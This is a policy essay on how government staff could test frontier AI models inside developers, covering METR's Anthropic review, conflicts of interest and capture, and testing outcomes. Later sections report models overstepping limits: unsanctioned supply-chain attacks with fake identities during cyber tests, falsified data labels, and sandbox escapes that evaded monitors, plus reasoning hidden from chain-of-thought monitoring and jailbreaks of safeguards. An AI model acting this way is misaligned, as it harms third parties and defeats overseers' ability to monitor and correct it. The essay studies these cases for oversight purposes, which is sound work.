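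A discrepancy between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report is more informative for anyone planning government access, because testing the public product could not have revealed it. In August the public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR judged the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

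In the companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What Anthropic redacted

Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but still thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

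Companies seem to redact more when outside reviewers have more access. In the pilot exercise of early 2026, METR reported no redactions that mattered to its conclusions beyond those it had marked, and Anthropic removed nothing from the October review. METR had stronger publication rights in November than in October, but the public saw less of the evidence, probably because the deeper investigation found more information that a competitor would want. A government team with employee-like access should expect more redaction too.

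Cotra argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other companies could copy methods that work, independent scientists could form their own views, and everyone could tell a competent evaluator from a friendly one. She accepted that some redaction was unavoidable, but the November assessment still falls well short of her standard.

The dispute has since reached Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted text on 27 November. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11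 December, arguing that a committee can receive in private what is too sensitive to publish. Whatever Anthropic decides, the exchange shows that giving a private evaluator access does not give the state access. A government that wants the evidence needs its own staff inside the company or a legal right to demand it.

### Can METR act as a check?

Four days after Amodei's essay, Gyges (2026) harshly criticized the whole idea in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answering "No" and arguing that METR lacked independence, staff and authority.

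On independence, Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that hosts some of them. Strict rules for accountants would probably disqualify such people. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to a foundation whose main donors are investors in Anthropic.

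The published work suggests that METR does not go easy on Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and badly framed. In October Anthropic could have stopped publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that they changed none of their conclusions when the company reviewed their text. The November assessment is weaker evidence, because its main finding supported what Amodei had already said in public and White wrote that the company broadly agreed with it. None of this removes the conflicts of interest. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should make any single grant less important, but the social ties remain. A finding that delayed a profitable launch would be stronger evidence of METR's independence.

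Gyges has a stronger point about staff. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR had two and a half people work on two related questions for eleven weeks, which is about six months of one person's work. That was enough to expose the discrepancy between the public and private reports, but it would not have been enough to monitor what the company's models were doing from day to day. To do the same work in a 30-day window, an agency would need six or seven people on one company, around a sixth of the forty that CAISSI's budget might pay for.

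The terms show that Gyges is almost completely right about authority. METR controls its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic can refuse a request for data, decides which findings count as sensitive and made the whole commitment voluntarily. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR once stated that it had not intended to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". I think the arrangement is better described as a good source of information than as a check. But Gyges is too quick to dismiss information, since regulators and parliaments cannot act on what they don't know.

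### What would differ for government employees

Replacing METR's team with civil servants would change who can see what, and who can demand that information from the reviewers. It would not by itself give the reviewers more authority, because they would still need the company's consent or a new law.

A security clearance determines which state secrets government employees may see, but it gives them no right to a company's secrets. Cleared staff can run classified tests and learn from intelligence agencies who is trying to steal the weights. But vetting often takes months and generally favours citizens, which is a drawback in a field that recruits worldwide. An agency could reserve clearance for the people who need it and let the others start work on evaluation awareness or monitoring, where little of the relevant knowledge is secret.

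Trade-secret law should make companies more willing to accept officials. American federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorisation face a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. Britain relies more on the duty of confidence and on employment contracts, because its Official Secrets Act covers only certain subjects, such as defence and intelligence. In both countries a law could authorise officials to publish particular facts, such as a failed safety test, over a company's objection, but METR has no prospect of gaining that power.

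Companies that share information with a government body may worry that journalists or competitors will obtain it through freedom of information requests, which do not apply to a private nonprofit such as METR. American law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, an agency no longer has to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm, provided the company keeps the information private and, at least on the safest reading, received an assurance of confidentiality. British law protects information received in confidence and has a separate exemption for commercial interests, under which officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure.

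These exemptions protect most of what a developer cares about, but the US Freedom of Information Act doesn't authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. A company might therefore insist that government staff read sensitive material on the company's machines and take no copies. The agency would then have no copies to hand over, but it also couldn't prove later what its staff saw. A reasonable compromise would let the agency keep its findings and notes while the company preserves the underlying evidence, unaltered, for an agreed number of years.

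Each new person with access also gives thieves another target. In August, METR (2026) described two security incidents it had experienced. In March, attackers stole an access key for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

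If we assume that each of six evaluators has a 0.5% chance a year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one of them does is about 3%. That adds little to the risk at a company with thousands of employees, who are each exposed in the same way. But evaluators can see across teams, so one of their accounts may be more useful to a spy than an ordinary engineer's. Copying material to a government network also gives attackers a second target, and governments lose data too. In 2015 the US personnel agency disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people.

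The October terms address part of this by having METR's team use company equipment. Government staff could work the same way, with the weights kept on the company's servers. They could also divide access so that no single stolen account exposes everything. In a team of six, two might study the training methods while the others work with the model and its logs.

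## Recruiting staff and keeping them independent of the company

A government team with access to a developer's systems needs people who understand those systems. Developers want the same people and can pay them far more. An agency that hires them must then keep them serving the public while they work daily alongside the company's staff.

### The skills a team needs

Most of the team should be professional model evaluators. Much of their work is finding out why a test gave the result it did. If a model fails to break into a simulated network, it may lack the skill, the testing software may have crashed, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately failed it. Security specialists build those simulated networks and can also judge how easily somebody could steal the model.

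A biologist can tell whether a model's instructions would work in a laboratory, whereas a software engineer may be convinced by a protocol for growing a virus that fails at the second step. Few nuclear scientists know the relevant secrets, so it makes more sense to borrow those who do from a weapons laboratory for a few weeks than to station one at each company.

Somebody also has to choose what the team investigates. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* who could turn "we should probably look into X" into a workable plan. The manager doesn't have to be a machine-learning researcher, but must know the subject well enough for researchers to accept being told to stop a project.

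*Building AI Surge Capacity*, by the legal think tank LawAI, sorts AI security experts into eight groups, from red-teamers to specialists in hardware and data forensics. None of the eight covers public services. An agency that recruits only from such a list will have nobody who knows which mistakes cost a benefits claimant money, and will struggle to steer model design towards needs like these. One experienced caseworker would help a lot, and would be much easier to hire than another machine-learning engineer.

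### Pay, clearance and departures

UK AISI offers most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, according to the same advertisement. Ordinary civil service pay makes up only part of this. At the top level, recruits receive a base salary of £74,605 and a technical allowance of £70,395. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, or about £21,600 at that level.

Most American federal salaries are capped just below $200,000. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research posts at roughly $315,000 to $560,000, excluding shares. The British institute's top salary is about $190,000, so someone at the bottom of Anthropic's range would take a pay cut of around 40% to join it. If CAISI matched Anthropic's pay, at $600,000 a person including overheads, its $10 million budget would cover sixteen people and no computing.

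UK AISI tries to attract staff by advertising freedom from commercial pressure, opportunities to publish and early access to several companies' models, which no single developer can offer. Prestige also affects recruitment. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) lists low-prestige jobs, poor pay and burdensome hiring among the reasons AI specialists avoid federal work.

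A recruit who accepts the salary may still wait months to start. LawAI found that even expedited American hiring routinely takes three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year. Many clearances are open only to citizens, and past drug use may disqualify people or deter them from applying. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that CISA, the US cyber defence agency, had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September.

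Britain makes more exceptions. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. Not every role needs vetting. For those that do, the usual minimum is two years of recent British residence, or ten for the highest level, although the August advertisement asked for five years at the middle level.

Keeping people has been harder in the United States. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 neither the US AI Safety Institute nor its parent agency had a permanent leader. The institute's successor has since lost two more directors. The wider cuts of 2025 fell heavily on new specialists. The think tank Brookings calculated that about a quarter of federal AI job listings dated from 2024 or later, so many of the people hired were still on probation when the dismissals began and were easy to remove.

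UK AISI has had more stability and more money (£66 million a year, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page), but its senior scientists have changed too. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist in June 2026 and had given up the post by November. An agency should expect such turnover and document how its tests work, so that staff can still use them after the people who designed them leave.

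### Calling up experts in a crisis

LawAI proposes a national AI reserve corps to address the shortage. The government would vet and clear outside experts in advance, train them together in regular exercises, and call them up for incidents such as the theft of a frontier model's weights. Reservists would serve for short periods as special government employees, a status for temporary advisers, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The America First Policy Institute has proposed a similar "Tech Force Reserve", so the idea has some support on the political right.

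A reserve would save weeks of paperwork in an emergency and cost much less than keeping hundreds of specialists on the payroll. However, many of the best candidates work for frontier developers, and a developer dealing with an emergency will want its own experts working on it. LawAI acknowledges that employers may resist lending them. An OpenAI engineer would also have a conflict of interest when investigating an accident at OpenAI or at a competitor such as Anthropic.

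Reservists would also arrive knowing the field but not the company. They would need someone who knew where the logs were and which employees to ask. A reserve therefore works best as an addition to a permanent team, and a government that had to choose between them should fund the permanent team.

### How a supervisor comes to serve the company

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, friendly relations with a company are not enough to show capture. An evaluator who has lunch with the developer's engineers every day but still reports a dangerous flaw has not been captured.

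In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Most didn't think the industry had already captured American AI policy, but many worried about its influence. In nine of the 17 interviews, experts said companies exert influence by managing information. This is a serious problem for government testers, who depend on the developer for almost everything they know about an unreleased model. UK AISI attributes its "privileged access" to close collaboration with companies. If a harsh report could end that collaboration, AISI staff have a reason to soften the report, even if nobody at the company threatens them.

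A shared outlook is harder to detect because it can develop without anyone acting improperly. Evaluators and developers often come from the same university departments, read the same papers and admire the same researchers. The influence that companies gain through their status came up in seven of the interviews. Evaluators who think like the company may overlook the same problems, or judge a risk tolerable because everyone they respect does. But some safety researchers left developers because they disagreed with the company, so a former employee may well be a tougher critic than an outsider.

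The hope of a job at the company can influence staff long before they apply. An evaluator who wants to work there in two years may avoid embarrassing the company now. They may also do excellent work to impress it, which makes the effect hard to measure.

### Who has moved between government and developers

UK AISI recruited much of its leadership from developers. Irving and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before becoming the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The Cabinet Office announced her latest role in September (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). It would be difficult to build such an institute without people like them, because few others have seen a frontier model in training.

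Officials have also moved from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly directed the US AI Safety Institute when it signed its testing agreement with Anthropic in August 2024. She left in February 2025 and then joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the British institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft later that year and said he would give his pay to charity. A competitor that had received a bad report from either institute would have reason to wonder whether these officials had favoured a future employer while in office, though neither move shows that they did.

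Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* gives more systematic evidence from 27 former chief AI officers, the officials in charge of how federal agencies use AI. For most of them, the role reinforced an existing career rather than redirecting it. This counts against the idea that officials commonly use such jobs to break into the industry. It is less reassuring about people who came from industry, since returning there also continues an existing career. Greg Barbaccia, the government's chief information officer, returned to the software contractor Palantir in July (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*). Chief AI officers also don't test unreleased models, so a study of evaluators might find something different.

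The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, has counted more than 100 former senior Biden officials who went to companies in the AI industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Some of these companies have large businesses outside AI, however, and the count does not show how many officials went elsewhere.

Past work for a developer can also end a government job. Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, headed the American centre for four days in April, according to a letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) to the Commerce Secretary. MeriTalk relayed a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. Agencies should decide what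 counts as a conflict of interest before they hire anyone, and apply the same rule to former staff of every developer.

### The New York Fed's examiners

Banking offers the best-documented example of supervisors who worked close to powerful companies and deferred to them. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had examiners assigned to each of the largest banks, yet it missed much of what led to the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a former banker and finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why.

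Beim interviewed the bank's supervisors and concluded that they deferred too much to the companies they examined. As a result, they looked for problems less aggressively and didn't follow up forcefully on those they found. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Examiners also hesitated to contradict their managers, and the search for consensus weakened findings as they moved up the hierarchy. Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up, even if they were disruptive.

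In the hiring that followed, the New York Fed recruited Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, in late 2011 and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014. In one, the Fed's senior supervisor at Goldman described Goldman's deal with the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". He and his colleagues raised their concerns only mildly when they met Goldman. Afterwards, a colleague worried that pressing harder might discourage Goldman from disclosing such things in future.

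Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, which Goldman disputed. Her superior pressed her to change that conclusion and she refused. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months, and said this was purely because of her performance. A federal judge threw out her lawsuit, partly because the guidance she accused Goldman of ignoring was not a law or regulation. The recordings came from one side of the dispute, but they match what Beim found two years before she arrived.

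Most of this applies to AI. Government evaluators at a developer would also depend on company staff for information and have managers who value the relationship with the company. Without bank examiners' legal powers, they would have even more reason to stay on good terms with it. Banks also have to meet numerical requirements, such as minimum capital, whereas it is easier for a developer to persuade evaluators to soften a judgment that a model is too dangerous to release.

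A later case involving Goldman shows how problems can arise after an examiner moves to a bank. In 2014 a Goldman banker who had come from the New York Fed obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague there. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator and a $36.3 million fine to the Federal Reserve Board.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do this on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing selected and managed these employees itself. By the time of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of around 45 people oversaw about 1,500 of them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated about a third of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing, and almost nine-tenths by late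 2016.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to bring the nose down, and let it act on the reading of a single sensor. In 2016 the company extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the tail at one time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to force down the noses of two aircraft, which crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not find out about the 2016 changes until after the first crash.

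Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that some of Boeing's authorised employees had known about a worrying simulator test and had not told the FAA. In the test, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve these employees individually, and Boeing's managers face penalties for interfering with them.

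Government employees at an AI developer would not be in the same position, because the company could not promote or dismiss them. The developers' own safety teams are a closer parallel, since a small government office may have to take their results on trust. UK AISI and CAISI also have no power to refuse a model, whereas the FAA could refuse to certify the aircraft.

The late change to MCAS should worry AI testers more than any other part of the story. After the government has tested a model, the developer can change it with a few more days of post-training and describe the change as minor. An agreement should therefore require the company to report every later change to the model or its safeguards, and let the government staff decide which changes need another test.

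### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The bank and aircraft cases suggest that supervisors' incentives matter, but neither isolates their effect. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan isolated it with an experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to commission yearly pollution audits from private firms. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news could expect to lose a customer.

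The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the usual system. For the other, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

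Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. Some firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement can't have come from hiring better people. Plants in the reformed system responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

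Under the White House accord on AI, each developer chooses its own evaluator, which was also the weakness of Gujarat's original system. Gujarat's remedy would need some adaptation for AI. Random assignment is easy with hundreds of plants and many audit firms, but only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model. A pollution reading also has a correct value, whereas two competent teams may disagree about how dangerous a model is. And because the Gujarat experiment introduced several changes together, its results don't show how much each contributed. Re-checks would be the easiest part to copy. UK AISI and CAISI could each repeat a random tenth of the other's tests, if developers agreed to give both the model.

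### Rules for the team, and what they cost

**The state should pay the staff.** No salary, bonus or travel money should come from the developer. Staff will earn less as a result, and fewer people will apply. If the budget is too small, a legislature can charge developers a compulsory fee and put it in a central fund, much as the US nuclear regulator recovers most of its costs from the companies it licenses. The fee must not depend on what the staff find.

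**Staff should own no shares in any frontier developer.** Barring them only from work on their former employer isn't enough, because someone with OpenAI shares also gains when a rival's launch is delayed. Diversified funds can be exempt, since almost every pension holds some Google or Microsoft shares. The rule will be expensive for the people an agency most wants to hire. Employees of private companies can often sell their shares only at certain times, and LawAI notes that few will give them up for a short appointment. American officials who must sell can sometimes defer the tax, which helps a little.

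**Staff should rotate between companies.** The US nuclear regulator generally limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one site. That is too long for AI, where a company may replace its main model several times in a year, and two or three years seems more reasonable. But if a newcomer needs six months to learn a company's systems, that takes up a quarter of a two-year posting or a sixth of a three-year one. The agency should stagger the moves so that each company always has someone experienced. Developers will also object if an evaluator goes straight to a competitor with fresh knowledge of their secrets, so each person should spend a few months at headquarters between postings.

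**Staff should wait before joining a company they have evaluated.** Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Most other federal employees can take such a job immediately, though they face limits on lobbying their old agency or representing a company before it. A year is a long time in AI, and a long ban will put off good applicants, so six months on full pay would be a fair compromise for junior staff. If 15 of UK AISI's 100 technical staff left each year, half of them for developers, and the average salary was £125,000, paying for the wait would cost about £470,000, less than 1% of the institute's budget. The rule should be in legislation rather than in contracts, because California, where most of the developers are based, refuses to enforce many agreements that stop people from changing jobs.

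Staff who start talking to a developer about a job should also have to declare it and stop working on that company's models the same day. Federal law already requires American officials to stay out of matters that affect a prospective employer. Losing one person this way noticeably weakens a team of six, so the agency needs a replacement ready.

**Staff should have a protected right to dissent.** An evaluator who disagrees with the team's conclusion should be able to attach a written objection. Managers should have to pass it on unchanged to the head of the agency and an outside reviewer. The US nuclear regulator has a formal procedure for this. Segarra's case shows that protecting only reports of lawbreaking is too narrow, because most disputes about a model will concern professional judgment. Some objections will be wrong or tiresome. Dissent also takes time, so in the last days before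 a launch the agency may have to send the company its warning immediately and let the objection follow.

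## Finding harmful behaviour before release and getting it fixed

Once the government team has its access and rules, it agrees with the company on what counts as harm. The government staff test the model and report their findings privately, the company fixes the flaws, and the staff test the fixes. The company then decides whether to release the model, and testing continues after release. The company makes most of the decisions in this cycle, which can fail at any step.

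### Who decides at each step

The definition of harm that testers and the company agree on determines which findings the company will accept. When UK AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, it used OpenAI's own definition of misuse, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A company can hardly dispute its own standard, but using that standard gives testers no agreed way to report harm that the company's policy permits.

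Experts wrote the questions for DualChem, the chemistry benchmark from Scale AI and CAISSI, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. FedScoop reports that Scale withholds the questions so that models cannot learn them in training. The partners announced their project in February 2025 but released the benchmark 20 months later, after developers had replaced their leading models. The models also rated the severity of the questions very differently from the experts. A developer with a poor score could dispute the experts' judgement of severity, and that disagreement would be easier to settle before the test.

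Government staff usually choose how to test, but the company decides how long they have. UK AISI did not finish its tests of how easily GPT-6 Astra could evade monitoring during long tasks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. Staff also have to watch what happens during their tests, because scores alone can miss harmful behaviour. In one case that UK AISI described, the score would have shown only that the model failed the task. A mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible, and the model tried to cheat by reaching the institute's testing systems from the open internet. The attempt triggered a security alert but did no damage.

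The findings then go to the company and to other parts of government. By the time AISI published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had tested more than 30 models and shared the results mainly through those private channels. Secrecy gives a developer time to fix a flaw before criminals hear of it, but it also means the public cannot tell whether the company fixed the flaw or decided to tolerate it.

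The company decides whether to repair a flaw, limit the damage or do nothing. The testing agreement should at least require a written answer to each serious finding within a fixed number of days, signed by someone senior enough to delay the launch.

Retesting is the easiest step to skip. A fix may stop the exact attack the testers reported but leave a close variant open, and the engineers who wrote the fix are badly placed to notice. The original testers therefore need the fixed version and enough time to attack it. If they report a problem three days before launch, the company may manage to fix it but could release the fix before anyone has tested it properly.

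Government staff can keep testing a model with better tools after its launch. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. AISI published it on 1 December 2026, three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A result like this gives the company no single flaw to repair, because the same skill helps people who defend networks. The company can only strengthen the safeguards or restrict who uses the model.

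### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2025

The two companies both published accounts of their work with government testers on 12 September 2025. These accounts remain the most detailed public descriptions of government findings that led to fixes.

OpenAI's first case concerned ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI's staff understand the design, but they attacked the version that OpenAI had already released. They found two new flaws that, under certain conditions, would have let a skilled attacker take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

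The case is good evidence that specialists in both cybersecurity and machine learning are worth having, but customers were already using the product, so it is weak evidence that government staff catch harm before release. OpenAI does not say whether CAISI attacked the repaired version.

UK AISI's biological work came closer to the full cycle. It began in May and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. The institute's staff attacked prototypes of the safeguards, looking for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the staff attacked them again. OpenAI also built special test versions in response to what the staff found.

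The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to correct how it enforced its policies or to retrain its classifiers. OpenAI also kept a set of the institute's jailbreaks and tested its monitoring against them, which helps stop old flaws from returning. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the safeguards, and they set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried the same thing.

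UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, though only OpenAI has reported this conclusion publicly. OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the government's work.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two government bodies tested several early versions of the company's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. They could see the scores the classifiers gave each request, and during critical periods they talked to Anthropic's engineers every day. They found several ways to get dangerous material past the classifiers, and Anthropic responded to most of them with patches or better detection.

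One universal jailbreak exposed a weakness in the design of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic restructured them to deal with the whole class of attacks rather than blocking only that one. A company under pressure to launch would have been tempted by the narrower fix, which is quicker and stops the reported attack just as well. Anthropic said that government testers found flaws both before and after deployment, but did not say when they found this one, so this flaw is not a confirmed example of one caught before release.

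The governments have vouched for these accounts but added little to them. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed both collaborations and referred readers to the companies for details. NIST said the companies' posts describe "concrete security improvements" that resulted from CAISI's work. Neither government published its original findings, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies left out flaws they failed to fix.

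Some separate evidence suggests that safeguards improved. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested. The figures support the companies' claim of progress but can't show how much of it the companies would have made alone.

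### Testing what models do unprompted

The 2025 cases mostly concerned what a criminal could do with a model. In 2026 government staff put more effort into studying what a model might do on its own, and an accident in one of their own tests gave them a reason to do so.

In July, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access, in which the model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, according to UK AISI (2026), the model attempted a supply-chain attack. It tried to plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt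 did no real-world harm.

The accident also led the institute to pause its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring. It resumed most of its testing only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during the pause. A government that relies on one testing body should therefore plan for a month or two in which that body can't do some of its most important work.

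UK AISI found a safer way to test Astra before release. Other AI models simulated the entire exercise, including the internet, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. Someone appeared to have left the simulated internet access on by accident, and earlier attempts at the task had failed. Staff also switched off the classifiers that normally block attacks.

Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It invented identities, and in some runs it made useful contributions to a simulated software project to win the developers' trust before offering them malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in only two of 500 runs. The higher figure in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) comes from the institute's fuller report and probably reflects a different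 set of scenarios.

Clearer instructions are an easy and effective fix for this problem, but people giving a model a difficult task will not always remember to list everything it mustn't do. Astra also considered the limits in every run of a subset that UK AISI examined more closely, so it did not simply overlook them. It often asked the user for permission, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

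OpenAI had built its own test for this kind of behaviour after the Hugging Face incident. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that Astra never went beyond its authorised target, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards. However, in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), UK AISI found that Astra attacked outside targets more often than Sol.

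A plausible explanation is that Astra had learned to resist temptations like those in the Hugging Face incident without learning the general rule. Six days after launch, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify how its test related to the model's training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. The disagreement is probably the best argument from 2026 for government testers, because a company that tests only for the failures it has just trained against can easily conclude that it has solved the problem.

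The institute also tested whether Astra would sabotage safety research without being told to. It asked Astra to help with this research in a simulated AI company and found no instances of sabotage. Apollo Research, which had three days for testing, did find some in a different test. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol.

### Models that monitors struggle to follow

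Government staff have also tested whether a company would notice if its model misbehaved. Developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) drew on UK AISI's pre-release tests and concluded that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

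One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results, explains that Astra could solve, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning cannot check steps the model doesn't write down.

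In another test, the institute told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out. Earlier models had managed less than 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

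The staff had asked Mythos 5.2 to escape, so these results measure its ability and don't show that it would try unprompted. They do show how much a developer would be relying on the model's good behaviour if it used a weak sandbox and a monitor that saw only actions.

OpenAI's tests also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. The company released it anyway, saying that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety limits. It also extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to customers' use of Astra whenever the model operates tools, and says it based that system on its experience of using Astra internally. OpenAI reported UK AISI's findings without describing any change to the model in response. It promised not to let models become harder to monitor beyond a certain limit unless it had new ways to show that a model was well behaved, but left the details for later.

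### How deep the repairs went

A developer that receives a government finding can change the product, the safeguards, the model's training or the release. The later changes in this list generally take more effort, and there is less public evidence of developers making them.

| Depth of change | Documented result of government testing | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patched product | OpenAI repaired two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI's account, which NIST endorsed in general terms |
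| Changed safeguard | OpenAI strengthened its biological safeguards; Anthropic redesigned its classifier system | The companies' accounts; UK AISI confirmed the collaborations and separately reported stronger safeguards across model generations |
| Changed post-training | None in these cases | None |
| Delayed or cancelled release | None in these cases | None |

The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA would also count as a changed safeguard, though it did not result from a test that the company had failed. The government's June 2026 interventions over two Anthropic models and GPT-5.6 affected releases, but it is unclear whether a finding by government testers prompted either intervention.

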